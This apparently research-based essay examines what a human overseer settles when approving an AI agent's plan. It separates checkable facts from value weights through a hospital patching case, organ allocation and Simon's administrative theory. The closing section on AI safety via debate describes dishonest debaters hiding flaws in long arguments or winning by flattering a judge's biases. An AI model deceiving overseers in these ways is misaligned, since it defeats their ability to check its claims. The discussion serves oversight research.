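# Facts an overseer can check and trade-offs an overseer must decide: what human approval of AI actions settles

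## What does an overseer decide when approving an AI's plan?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a scan, a developer tracking whether a model's accuracy slips over time, and a manager who has to approve what a system proposes before it acts. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

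The law leaves much open about what overseers should do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight, which grew out of a seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. The overseer's duties include catching inaccurate outputs and making normative judgments about justice and fairness, which are different kinds of work.

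In plan approval, which is a small part of this subject, the overseer is the person or body whose approval an AI system needs before it acts. Authorization is approval that actually gives the system permission, as opposed to just a click or signature. What the overseer decides by authorizing a plan is less obvious than it seems.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, typically breaks a decision into options, outcomes, probabilities and weights. Each option has possible outcomes, each outcome has a probability, and the weights express how much one outcome counts against another.

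An invented case shows the parts at work. A hospital network runs an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks on its own, to look after its computers. The agent finds a security flaw and proposes Plan A, which is to patch the servers tonight. The alternative, Plan B, is to wait for the weekend, when the clinics are quiet. The agent sends both to the network's security officer with these figures:

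| | Plan A: patch tonight | Plan B: wait for the weekend | What kind of item it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments delayed | 200 | 0 | Prediction |
| Chance of a breach exposing 100,000 patient records | 0.5% | 3% | Prediction |
| How much one exposed record counts against one delayed appointment | no figure | no figure | Choice |

Everything in the top two rows is a factual claim, a statement about what is or will be the case. These claims may be wrong. The patch might go in faster than expected and delay only 80 people, or the flaw might be harder to exploit than the agent thinks. But whether the claims are true doesn't depend on what the officer cares about. The bottom row depends on a value judgment, a judgment about what is good, acceptable or more important. An officer who cares a great deal about privacy and one who cares a great deal about prompt treatment could accept every number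 in the table and still pick different plans. The case is a trade-off because making the records safer makes care less punctual. The choice flips at a break-even weight, the relative importance of privacy and prompt treatment at which the two plans are equally good.

The request that reaches the officer is likely to be a sentence or two and a button, with no table sorting its claims by kind. "Patch tonight to avoid a serious breach risk" contains both a forecast and a preference, and the officer who presses the button accepts both.

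The list of options and the rule for weighing them are also part of the decision, and both are easy to miss. A human administrator might have thought of patching half the servers tonight, or of moving the fifty most urgent appointments to another site first. Whether such a plan would work is a factual question, but the officer can't choose it if it isn't on the list. To combine probabilities with weights, many textbooks multiply each outcome's probability by its weight and add the results. A more cautious rule puts extra emphasis on rare, very bad outcomes, and some researchers have proposed AI agents that are pessimistic in this sense and hand over to a human when the worst plausible outcome looks bad. How cautious to be about a 3% chance of a disaster is also a value judgment, although on an approval screen it would probably look like a technical setting.

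### Why a more capable AI sharpens the question

Checking a plan's predictions and deciding its trade-offs in a single step does little damage as long as the overseer knows more than the system. A senior administrator who has run a hundred maintenance nights can see an estimate of 200 appointments, think it sounds high, and redo it. She checks the predictions and makes the choice together, and has no particular reason to notice that they are separate tasks.

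Checking is hard even under easier conditions. In a workshop described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student answers. Each had a sample solution and twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which is about fifteen seconds per answer if they read them all. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, even though they could have done the grading themselves with enough time. The workshop was small, was meant to collect design ideas, and didn't measure how many errors people caught, so it is weak evidence about performance.

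Suppose the hospital's agent is better at forecasting breaches than anyone on the staff. The officer cannot recalculate the 3% estimate herself, and if she replaces it with a hunch, she will probably make the forecast worse. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, and that in some settings it may not be humanly possible. People are usually kept in the loop to catch the machine's mistakes, but that reason gets weaker as the machine gets better.

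The bottom row of the table is different because it depends on how many exposed records are as bad as one delayed appointment. Being good at forecasting breaches may not give the agent the right to decide that. If it doesn't, that decision is the part of the officer's job that remains, and her fifteen seconds would be better spent on it than on checking the forecast.

Existing accounts of good oversight give only limited help here. Faas and colleagues report an analysis by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has the means to intervene (causal power), knows enough to recognize and reduce risks (epistemic access), is in control of her own conduct, for example not drunk or exhausted (self-control), and is motivated to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A hospital officer could meet all four and still not know how to weigh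 records against appointments. The working definition has a similar gap because it measures oversight by reduced harm. Plan A reduces one harm and adds another, so nobody can say which approval was effective without first deciding how much each harm matters.

### Simon's two kinds of premise

The best-known attempt to separate checking facts from deciding trade-offs is Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, a study of organizations such as town halls and fire departments. It was first published in 1947, and the fourth and last edition is Simon (1997). Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics and also worked on artificial intelligence, treats an organization as a system for making decisions and examines what goes into each decision.

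Simon starts from chains of purposes. A man tightens his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to post a letter. Simon calls decisions value judgments insofar as they select final goals, and factual judgments insofar as they implement those goals. Lecture notes by Simonsen (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, quote a blunter version from the 1976 edition, in which "value" refers to oughts, "however certain", and "fact" to is'es, "however conjectural". The two versions do not quite match, since deciding how to install a patch implements a goal but is hardly a statement about what is. The blunter version is more useful for plan approval because it counts the 3% as a fact, shaky as it may be, and "patients' privacy matters" as a value, even if everybody agrees with it.

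Each decision rests on factual premises, which can be checked by observation, and value premises, which cannot. Simon had attended lectures by Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist. Logical positivists accepted as knowledge only what experience could verify, and *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants* (Dubnick, 2018) quotes Simon as saying that science is interested in sentences "only with regard to their verification". Simon gave the example of someone in business claiming that some alternative is good. He split this into two claims: that the alternative will lead to maximum profit, and that maximizing profit is good. Accounts and sales figures can help test the first claim but not the second.

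In Simon's account, value premises must be decided by whoever has the authority to set them, and observation can't replace that decision. A legislature sets an agency's objectives, and the agency's staff, who have technical knowledge the legislators lack, work out how to reach them. Simon thinks accountability depends on this arrangement. If a fire chief could decide for himself that parks were more important than fire trucks and turn his department into a recreation department, there would be no way to hold him responsible for anything.

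Simon gives the example of a new street. Someone has to decide on the design, the financing, whether to use a contractor, and so on. The purposes include fast and convenient travel, safety, property values, construction costs and a fair split of the bill among taxpayers. The relevant knowledge includes how smooth and durable each pavement is, what each route costs, and how each way of financing spreads the burden. Simon writes that the final decision depends both on the relative weight given to the objectives and on a judgment of how far any plan will attain each one. The hospital's decision about patches has the same structure.

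Simon recognized that the factual and value elements of a decision are hard to separate. Problems, he says, do not reach the administrator "carefully wrapped in bundles" with the two already sorted. Goals like "justice" or "the general welfare" are vague, and a single objective can contain both elements. For example, a police department arrests criminals partly as an end in itself and partly because it expects arrests to deter others, a factual expectation that might be false.

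He also argues that administrators weigh values against each other even when they don't mean to. A recreation administrator may never rank children's health against preventing delinquency, but if his program is mostly athletics for adolescent boys, he has in practice given weight to preventing delinquency. In the same way, approving a plan means accepting its trade-offs as well as its predictions. An officer who approves Plan A while thinking only about server uptime has still given up 200 appointments in exchange for a lower chance of a breach.

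How she weighs the two may depend on which unit she works in. Simon observed that people identify with their own unit and come to believe that its welfare matters more than the general welfare when the two conflict. A security officer will tend to give more weight to the records than to the appointments, and the head of a clinic will tend to do the reverse. Simon's remedy for the same problem in budgeting was a central office free of departmental loyalties.

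### Waldo's objection

The sharpest early criticism came from Dwight Waldo, a political scientist who had published his own book on public administration a year after Simon's. His 1952 article, *Desenvolvimento da teoria de administração democrática* (Waldo, 2012), reissued in translation by a Brazilian journal, describes how American reformers taught for a generation that administration could and should be kept apart from politics, until democracy came to seem foreign to the work of government offices. By the 1950s scholars were dropping that doctrine and growing doubtful about efficiency as the central idea of their field. Waldo presents Simon's book as a vigorously argued exception that defends an abstract science of administration built around efficiency.

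As Dubnick quotes him, Waldo objects that efficiency is not value-neutral, and that anyone who calls it neutral and then makes it the centre of a science of administration is committed "to nihilism, so long as the prescription is actually followed". Dubnick also collects Waldo's wider objections to separating facts from values. Waldo argues that the distinction is more logical than real, that it starts as a tool for analysis but becomes a program of action, with bad results, and that it separates means from ends, when joining them is "what administration is about".

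Simon answered in the journal's next issue, in a set of replies published under the original article's title, *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration* (Simon, Drucker and Waldo, 1952). Waldo had said that Simon's contributions were outstanding but had come when he broke free of his own method. Simon replied that a scientist whose conclusions do not follow from his premises "should be condemned, not flattered". He said he could find no definitions of Waldo's key terms and no systematic premises, and he suggested that political philosophers learn enough modern logic to attack the positivists on their own ground. These criticisms concern how Waldo argued, and nothing Dubnick quotes from the reply defends the split between facts and values. More than forty years later, when he received an award named after Waldo, Simon said that there had been no real conflict between them, only different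 priorities.

Simon's account of efficiency is less open to criticism than Waldo made it sound. Simon calls the efficiency criterion completely neutral about goals, but Simonsen quotes him adding that it "neither solves nor avoids" the problem of comparing the values that different courses of action attain. An instruction to choose the more efficient plan doesn't help the hospital until somebody has said how many appointments a record is worth. The distinction between facts and values also doesn't depend on logical positivism, which has since lost influence in the social sciences. According to a blog essay, *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, Simon tied the distinction to that school in the original text and restated it in more general terms in his later commentary.

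Waldo's worry about using the division between facts and values as a program of action is harder to dismiss. Giving the facts to experts and the values to the officer is a neat way to analyse a decision. But organizing a decision that way may leave the officer with finished numbers and a yes-or-no question, after somebody else has already chosen the options and decided that delay and exposure were the outcomes worth reporting.

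Simon writes that a person accepts authority when he lets another's decision guide his behaviour without independently examining its merits. By this definition, a superior can accept a subordinate's authority. An executive does so when he takes his secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without re-examining it, even though she reports to him. Likewise, an officer who approves Plan A because the agent recommended it, without examining its merits, has accepted the agent's authority, and the hospital has human approval for a decision that no human weighed. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar result, an illusion of control in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

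An overseer's approval could count as authorization on three main grounds. She may understand what the plan would do and what it would give up. She may have good reason to rely on the agent, or on the people who built and tested it. Or the plan may rest on factual claims that she can test, directly or with help, without taking the agent's word for them.

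## Why can't checked facts settle how to weigh outcomes?

Even if the hospital's security officer checks every figure in the agent's request and finds them all correct, she still has to choose a plan, and the figures don't determine which one she should choose. The usual explanation goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume.

### From Hume to the approval button

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarks that the moral writers he has read begin with statements about what is and is not so, then slip into statements about what ought to be. He thinks this change matters a great deal and that readers overlook it. He says anyone who introduces an "ought" must explain how it can follow from statements that contain no "ought". Many philosophers have read this as the logical claim that no set of purely factual statements entails a statement about what ought to be done. Simon's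 distinction between factual and value premises depends on the same idea.

Applied to the officer, the argument runs as follows:

1. "The hospital ought to choose Plan A over Plan B" is a claim about what ought to be done.
2. Factual claims alone never entail a claim about what ought to be done.
3. Everything the officer has checked (the delays, the chances of a breach, the number of records) is a factual claim.
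4. So the checked claims don't entail that the hospital ought to choose Plan A, even if they are all true.
5. To get from the checked claims to Plan A, someone has to add a judgment about how much exposed records count against delayed appointments.
6. So whoever approves Plan A either supplies such a judgment or accepts somebody else's.

A weight has to come from somewhere, but it needn't come from the officer. The hospital's board could have fixed one years ago, or the agent could guess the one she would choose. The conclusion that a human must decide requires another premise about who has the right to impose delays or exposures on patients. Simon's reason for requiring a human decision was accountability.

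The premise taken from Hume is about entailment, which is a stricter standard than ordinary evidence. Past attacks support the 3% figure without entailing it, and perhaps facts could support a weight in the same way. But disagreements about weights can differ from disagreements about estimates. If one analyst estimates 3% and another 5%, they can usually name the data that would bring them closer together. Two officers who disagree about the weight may already agree about all the data, including any that might be collected later.

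### The break-even weight

The expected number of exposures is the chance of a breach times the number of records. That is 0.5% of 100,000, or 500, under Plan A and 3% of 100,000, or 3,000, under Plan B. Plan A therefore results in 2,500 fewer expected exposures but causes 200 delays.

Let *w* be the number of exposed records that count as much as one delayed appointment. Measured in exposures, the total cost of each plan is:

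- Plan A: 500 + 200*w*
- Plan B: 3,000

The two options are equal when 200*w* = 2,500, so the break-even weight is 12.5 exposures per delay. An officer who uses a weight of 5 counts the 200 delays as 1,000 exposures, which is less than the 2,500 that patching tonight would prevent, so she patches tonight. An officer who uses a weight of 20 counts them as 4,000 and waits for the weekend. The officers could check the agent's work together, agree about every line and still make different decisions.

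The calculation does make the job easier, because the officer doesn't need an exact weight. She only has to decide whether delaying one appointment is worse than exposing 12 or 13 records. She can ask what kind of appointments they are (cancer scans or routine eye tests) and what the records contain. The answers are more facts, and they may change her mind, but she still has to judge how much they matter.

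Checking also matters because a corrected figure moves the break-even weight:

| Checked figures | Exposures Plan A saves | Delays Plan A causes | Break-even weight | Officer who uses 5 | Officer who uses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the request | 2,500 | 200 | 12.5 | Patch tonight | Wait |
| The patch goes in faster | 2,500 | 80 | 31.25 | Patch tonight | Patch tonight |
| The chance of a breach while waiting is 1% | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | Wait | Wait |

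So a checked fact can end the disagreement, but only if it pushes the break-even weight past both officers' weights.

Caution about rare disasters also changes the break-even weight. An officer who thinks one enormous breach is worse than many small ones might count each record in the enormous one twice. Plan A then saves the equivalent of 5,000 exposures and the break-even weight rises to 25, so she would patch tonight even with a weight of 20. More data about breaches would not settle whether she should count those records twice.

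### How far should a donated liver travel?

A country faces the same kind of trade-off when it decides who gets a donated liver. If the liver goes to the sickest patient, wherever she lives, patients in different regions get more equal access. But the liver then spends longer in transit, which costs money and can damage it.

Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, used a simulator to test different rules on US registry data from 2010 and 2011, with 20 runs for each rule. The rules belonged to seven families. Some divided the country into districts and others drew circles around the donor's hospital. One family ranked patients by a score, after giving first place to emergency cases near the donor:

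Score = MELD − λ × distance

MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) measures how urgently a patient needs a liver, and a higher number means greater urgency. The distance is from the donor's hospital to the patient's transplant centre, and λ is the number of points a patient loses per mile. Setting λ to zero means ignoring distance.

λ is a weight, and it has break-even values too. Take two invented patients, one with a MELD score of 34 who is 500 miles away and one with a score of 28 who is 200 miles away. The sicker patient leads by 6 points and is 300 miles farther off, so the two tie when λ is 0.02. At 0.01 the sicker patient gets the liver, 29 points to 26. At 0.03 the closer one does, 22 points to 19. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe the same effect for lungs, where a change of weights can reverse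 the order of two patients whose medical facts stay the same.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang uses the liver study as an example of a hard choice. By Wang's account, the researchers simulated hundreds of settings and recorded several results for each, including total deaths, how much access varied between regions, and how far the organs travelled. They plotted the results against each other. Some rules were dominated, meaning another rule did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Nobody has a reason to pick a dominated rule, so the researchers could drop those. The remaining rules form the Pareto frontier, where improving one result means making another worse. The researchers left the choice among these rules to the policy community.

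Wang adds that a rule with fixed settings makes the trade-off in advance. When a liver arrives, the software produces one ranked list, and no doctor has to decide that night how many deaths to accept for a fairer map, because whoever set λ has already decided that for every patient on the list. Approving such a rule is a much larger decision than approving one transplant. Wang finds the same pattern in self-driving cars, where engineers tune the weights for safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk.

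*Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, a review for doctors by Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), reports that overall mortality in the liver study was lowest under a points system that replaced MELD with OPOM. OPOM uses machine learning to predict which patients will die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In an earlier simulation under the existing district map, Bertsimas and colleagues found that OPOM saved an average of 418 more lives a year than MELD. But Kasiske and colleagues called it an open question whether transplant doctors would accept a "black box". They also expected the community to face difficult decisions under any points system, such as how much better a child's chance of a liver should be than an adult's.

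The simulator's forecasts can be wrong. Kasiske and colleagues compare them with what happened after a 2013 rule gave patients with MELD scores of 35 or more wider access to livers. The simulator forecast that these patients' transplant rate would rise from 862 to 1,258 per 100 years spent on the waiting list, and the real rate rose from 1,086 to 1,478. The review concludes that the simulator reliably predicts only the direction of change, but its figures suggest that even this is too generous. For the most urgent category, the simulator forecast that deaths would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years of waiting, but they fell from 542 to 396. Two rules that sit close together on a simulated frontier may therefore not differ in the way the plot suggests. A better simulator would fix this, but policymakers would still have to choose a point on the frontier.

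Policymakers have since made such choices. The United States replaced its regional boundaries for allocating livers with circles around the donor's hospital, to reduce regional differences in how sick patients are when they receive a transplant, according to *Current Burden of and Geographic Disparities in Liver Mortality* (2024). For lungs, the national transplant network adopted a points system in March 2023. Researchers had helped it compare policies along the frontier with the method described in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (2024), and their simulations projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list.

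Better predictions of transplant outcomes haven't removed the need to decide how to weigh those outcomes. *Beyond generic principles* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI in transplantation, reports that machine-learning models consistently predict better than older scores such as MELD, but that turning them into ethically governed allocation systems remains "substantially incomplete". Lin (2025) tested a rule that protects the most urgent patients from catastrophic harm and otherwise gives organs to those who gain most. With a strict threshold for harm, the rule selected more urgent patients, who gained less, and loosening the threshold raised total gains but passed over more urgent patients. Lin treats the threshold as a policy choice for people to review.

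### Voice or years of life

In the liver case a committee chooses for thousands of strangers, but checked facts also don't settle how to weigh outcomes when one person chooses for herself. In the 1970s, a patient with advanced cancer of the larynx (voice box) could have surgery that took away her normal speech, or radiation that usually preserved it but gave her a lower chance of survival.

Barbara McNeil, Ralph Weichselbaum and Stephen Pauker studied this choice in *Speech and Survival*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, about how they valued years of life with and without normal speech. They combined the answers with survival figures for surgery and radiation using expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. About 20% of the volunteers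 would have chosen radiation to keep their voices, and the rest would have chosen surgery. The survival figures were the same for everyone, so the difference came from how the volunteers valued speech and years of life.

In letters to the journal under the same title, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had laryngeal cancer, which limits what the study can show about people with the disease. The objection is a good reason to distrust the 20% figure, because a healthy executive may misjudge how he would feel about his voice, or about dying, after a diagnosis. But the objection does little to weaken the narrower point that people can accept the same survival figures and want different treatments.

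The same three researchers had already found something similar among real patients. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered them better odds of being alive in five years but carried a risk of dying from the operation, and the patients were quite averse to the possibility of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, they calculated that radiotherapy was the better plan for several patients. The attitudes came from interviews, and some patients might have chosen differently in the clinic. Still, a doctor who always recommends the treatment with the best five-year survival is also weighing outcomes, because that rule treats death next week as no worse than death in four years.

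### Deriving an ought from an is

One counterexample to Hume comes from the logician Arthur Prior, who pointed out that "He is a sea captain" implies "He ought to do what a sea captain ought to do". The inference is valid, but it gives the captain no guidance. Likewise, the hospital's security officer ought to do what a security officer ought to do, but she can't use that to choose between the two plans.

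The philosopher Charles Pigden explains that such examples are harmless because the inference stays valid when another word replaces "ought". With "loves", for instance, it becomes "He is a sea captain, so he loves to do what a sea captain loves to do." Prior's case still shows that the premise from Hume is too broad as stated. The premise should deny only that facts entail an "ought" with any content, and the argument about approval needs only this narrower claim.

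John Searle's example is more serious because its conclusion has content. Jones says to Smith, "I promise to pay you five dollars." Searle argues that by saying this Jones makes a promise, which places him under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Critics reply that the argument tacitly relies on accepting the institution of promising. An anthropologist could report that a society treats certain words as binding without personally thinking that anyone there ought to keep to them.

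Whoever is right about that, Searle's argument matters for the hospital because the hospital has obligations. Suppose it has signed a contract to patch every serious flaw within 24 hours. Once the officer confirms that the contract exists and the flaw is serious, few people would say she is free to choose the weights. But Searle's conclusion holds only if other things are equal. In a trade-off they usually aren't. The hospital has also promised 200 people an appointment, and confirming that both promises exist doesn't settle which should take priority.

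### Could someone check the correct weight?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true no matter what anybody thinks. If they are right, there may be a correct number of exposed records to weigh against one delayed appointment, say 8. The officer who uses 20 would then be mistaken, much as if she had miscounted the appointments. A sufficiently capable AI might find the correct number before any human did.

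Realism holds that there is a correct weight, but it provides no test for finding it. Analysts who disagree about how long the patch will take can try it on a spare server, but no similar trial can show whether the weight should be 8 or 20. If the agent reported that the correct weight was 8, the officer couldn't confirm it independently, so the claim would not be checkable even if it were true.

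A realist can fairly reply that experiment isn't the only way to check something. Mathematicians check proofs, and people test moral views for consistency. An officer who uses a weight of 8 tonight but refused a very similar trade last month should at least wonder why, and an agent could help her by noticing such conflicts. But consistency doesn't determine which weight is right, since officers who always use 5 and officers who always use 20 both pass the test. If philosophers ever agreed on a method that did determine it, the weight would become something to check, and the case for leaving it to a person would have to rest on authority alone.

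Another approach treats people's preferences, which researchers can measure, as the correct weights. A doctor who learns that a patient would give up a year of life to keep her voice has learned a fact. To recommend radiation, though, the doctor also needs the principle that the patient's own preference should decide. Few people would dispute that principle for a treatment that mostly affects the patient. Organ allocation is harder because a liver given to one patient can't go to another. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) considers the possibility that public preferences alone won't solve this problem, and suggests balancing and ranking ethical values to make the weighting explicit. Anyone who runs a survey must also decide whether to ask patients, donors or everybody, and whether the majority's preferences should override those of dying patients.

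### Disputes that end once the facts are known

The economist Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that when disinterested citizens disagree about economic policy, they mostly disagree about its effects. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want less poverty, he argued, but supporters expect it to reduce poverty and opponents expect it to put poor people out of work. If disputes about AI plans are usually like this, checking the facts well would resolve most of them, and how an overseer weighs outcomes would rarely matter.

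Friedman's point is right about many disputes. If the patch delays only 80 people, the officers who use 5 and 20 both want to patch tonight, and arguing about privacy and prompt care would waste their time. It makes sense for them to check the figures first and argue about weights only if they still disagree.

But checking can also uncover a disagreement. Two officers who believe the figure is 80 will agree to patch tonight and may conclude that they share the same values, but they will disagree if they learn that the true figure is 200. In the cancer studies, the volunteers all had the same survival figures, so more research on survival might have moved the break-even point but would not have made them care equally about their voices. How often disputes over AI plans will resemble Friedman's minimum wage example is an empirical question, and it probably varies a lot from one kind of plan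 to another.

### When one option is better on every count

Facts come closest to settling a choice on their own when one option dominates the rest. Suppose someone at the hospital proposes Plan C, moving tonight's 200 appointments to another site at the same hour and then patching. Plan C delays nobody and leaves a 0.5% chance of a breach. It beats Plan A on delays and Plan B on breaches, and is no worse than either on the other measure. The officer who uses 5 and the officer who uses 20 both choose it. They still need the value judgment that delays and exposures are bad, but nobody at the hospital disputes it.

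Clear dominance is rarer in practice than a list of averages may suggest. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) compares a new points system with the current circles, in simulations of three years with 50 runs each. Under the points system, average deaths fell from 7,771 to 7,679 and the average distance a liver travelled fell from 273 to 264 nautical miles. It may well be the better policy, but travel distances rose for the sickest patients, so someone who cares especially about their organs' time in transit has a reason to hesitate. Dominance also depends on which outcomes somebody chose to measure. Plan C might no longer look free of downsides if the request also reported overtime for the nurses at the other site.

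Some choices are easy even when neither option dominates. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on a Pareto frontier, since choosing the first means going without the second, yet nobody finds the choice difficult. The officer's choice can also be easy if every weight she could defend lies on the same side of the break-even weight, because she can then decide without settling on one. If the patch had delayed only two appointments, for example, the break-even weight would have been 1,250 exposures per delay, and few if any of her colleagues would have wanted to wait for the weekend. There may also be pairs of options that no weights can rank, but that is a separate problem.

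## Which claims in a plan can an overseer check?

The break-even calculations assumed that the hospital's security officer had checked the agent's figures. She can easily check some of them, alone or with help, but for others she has to take the agent's word, even though they are also statements of fact.

| Kind of claim | Example from the hospital | How the officer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The patched program can never read outside its own block of memory | Run a small proof-checking program that she trusts |
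| Measured | 200 appointments are booked during tonight's maintenance | Count them, or ask a clerk to |
| Forecast with a track record | The patch will take four hours | Compare the agent's earlier estimates with how long earlier patches took |
| One-off or long-range forecast | Waiting for the weekend carries a 3% chance of a breach | No direct check, only the data and reasoning behind it |
| Counterfactual | Last month's patch prevented a breach | No direct check, only a rough comparison with hospitals that didn't patch |

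Claims with proofs are the easiest to check. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a simple program can check every step. The proof covers only the statement it proves, though, so someone still has to measure whether the hospital's servers behave like the mathematical model in the proof.

The officer can't check tonight's forecast until the night is over, but she can check the agent's track record. If the agent has forecast a 10% chance of running late on each of a hundred nights, the work should have run late on about ten of them. The record helps only if tonight is like those nights. The 2013 liver rule gave the transplant simulator a mixed track record in this way.

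The 3% is much harder to check. If the hospital waits and nothing happens, the officer learns almost nothing, because that outcome was 97% likely if the agent was right and 99% likely if the true chance was 1%. Yet the difference matters, because an officer who uses a weight of 5 should patch tonight at 3% and wait at 1%. A hundred similar waits would produce about three breaches on average at the higher figure and one at the lower, and luck could easily hide that gap. A thousand waits would probably reveal it, but no hospital leaves that many serious flaws open to test an estimate. Hospitals could pool their records, but someone would then have to judge whether this flaw resembles the ones in the pool.

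Counterfactual claims have a different problem. "Plan A saves 2,500 expected exposures" compares two futures, and the hospital will see only one of them. A randomized trial can compare outcomes between large groups of similar people who receive different treatments, but it can't show what would have happened at one hospital on one night under the other plan.

### Factual questions that science can't answer

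Alvin Weinberg, an American physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions trans-scientific in his essay *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), meaning that people can put them to science but can't use science to answer them.

Weinberg's main example was the genetic effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments with high doses suggested that 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate in mice by about half a percent. Weinberg reported that confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at the 60% level. He made the same point about a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, which is so improbable that measuring its probability would require building perhaps a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years.

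These questions have true answers. The dose either raises the mutation rate by that much or it doesn't, whatever anyone thinks about nuclear power. A claim can therefore be factual but uncheckable, like the hospital's 3%.

Weinberg also used "trans-scientific" for questions about human societies, which he thought too variable for strict science, and for choices between scientific projects, which he said depend on what is valuable. Testing more mice would settle the radiation question, but more data wouldn't settle which project deserves the money. An officer who hears that a question is "beyond science" should find out whether it needs more data, concerns something too variable for strict science, or depends on a judgment of value.

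She can examine the 3% figure by asking how many attackers are already looking for this flaw, how many hospitals with the same software have suffered a breach, and whether her own network blocks the usual route in. Each answer is easier to check than the figure itself. But there may be hundreds of such questions, many of them technical, and she may not know which ones matter.

### How debate helps a weaker judge

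One proposal for finding the pieces that matter is to have a second AI look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game for two AI systems and a human judge:

1. Both systems see a question or a proposed action.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
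5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems answering the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until it reaches something she can judge for herself, without having to think of the passport problem or compare every destination.

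The debate can stay short because a strong opponent attacks the weakest point. If the best available attack on a proposed trip to Bali fails, that is evidence that the others would too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

Suppose the hospital has 4,000 appointments this week and the agent claims that exactly 200 of them depend on the servers it wants to patch. Reading all 4,000 would take the officer days. In a debate, the agent must also state how many of the 200 are in each half of the list, for example 120 and 80, and the officer checks that the two numbers add up to 200. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the two is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After twelve splits, the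 officer has done twelve additions and one appointment remains, which she looks up. If the agent's figures are right, the opponent has no false half to point to and loses. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers.

"AI Safety via Debate" also includes a theorem about which problems a judge can answer with help. Computer scientists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone within a reasonable time limit can answer the problems in a class called P. With one adviser whose answers she can check, she can answer those in NP. With two advisers who debate as well as possible, she can answer those in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The paper presents these results as analogies, since they assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

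*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any yes-or-no problem that debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript such a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the problem's size therefore adds a fixed amount of work. But each place is a single symbol, and understanding a paragraph about network security takes a human more than reading its symbols.

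### What debate assumes

The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. If the claim is false, the debater who is better at lying wins.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a problem for debate called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest system hides a flaw somewhere in a long argument. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess where the flaw is, and so may be unable to show the judge a wrong step. Even when the opponent does find a lie, the judge may not recognize it. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) dropped this rule from their experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, partly because a judge can't always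 tell whether a debater has lied.

Debate also needs a judge who is good enough to begin with. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out her bias may become less biased, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed will reward the system that confirms them. They suspect that debate makes judgments worse when the judge's ability is below some threshold, though they call this only an intuition.

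The most important assumption for plan approval is that the argument ends in something the judge can see. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This worked because debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. The same paper notes that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

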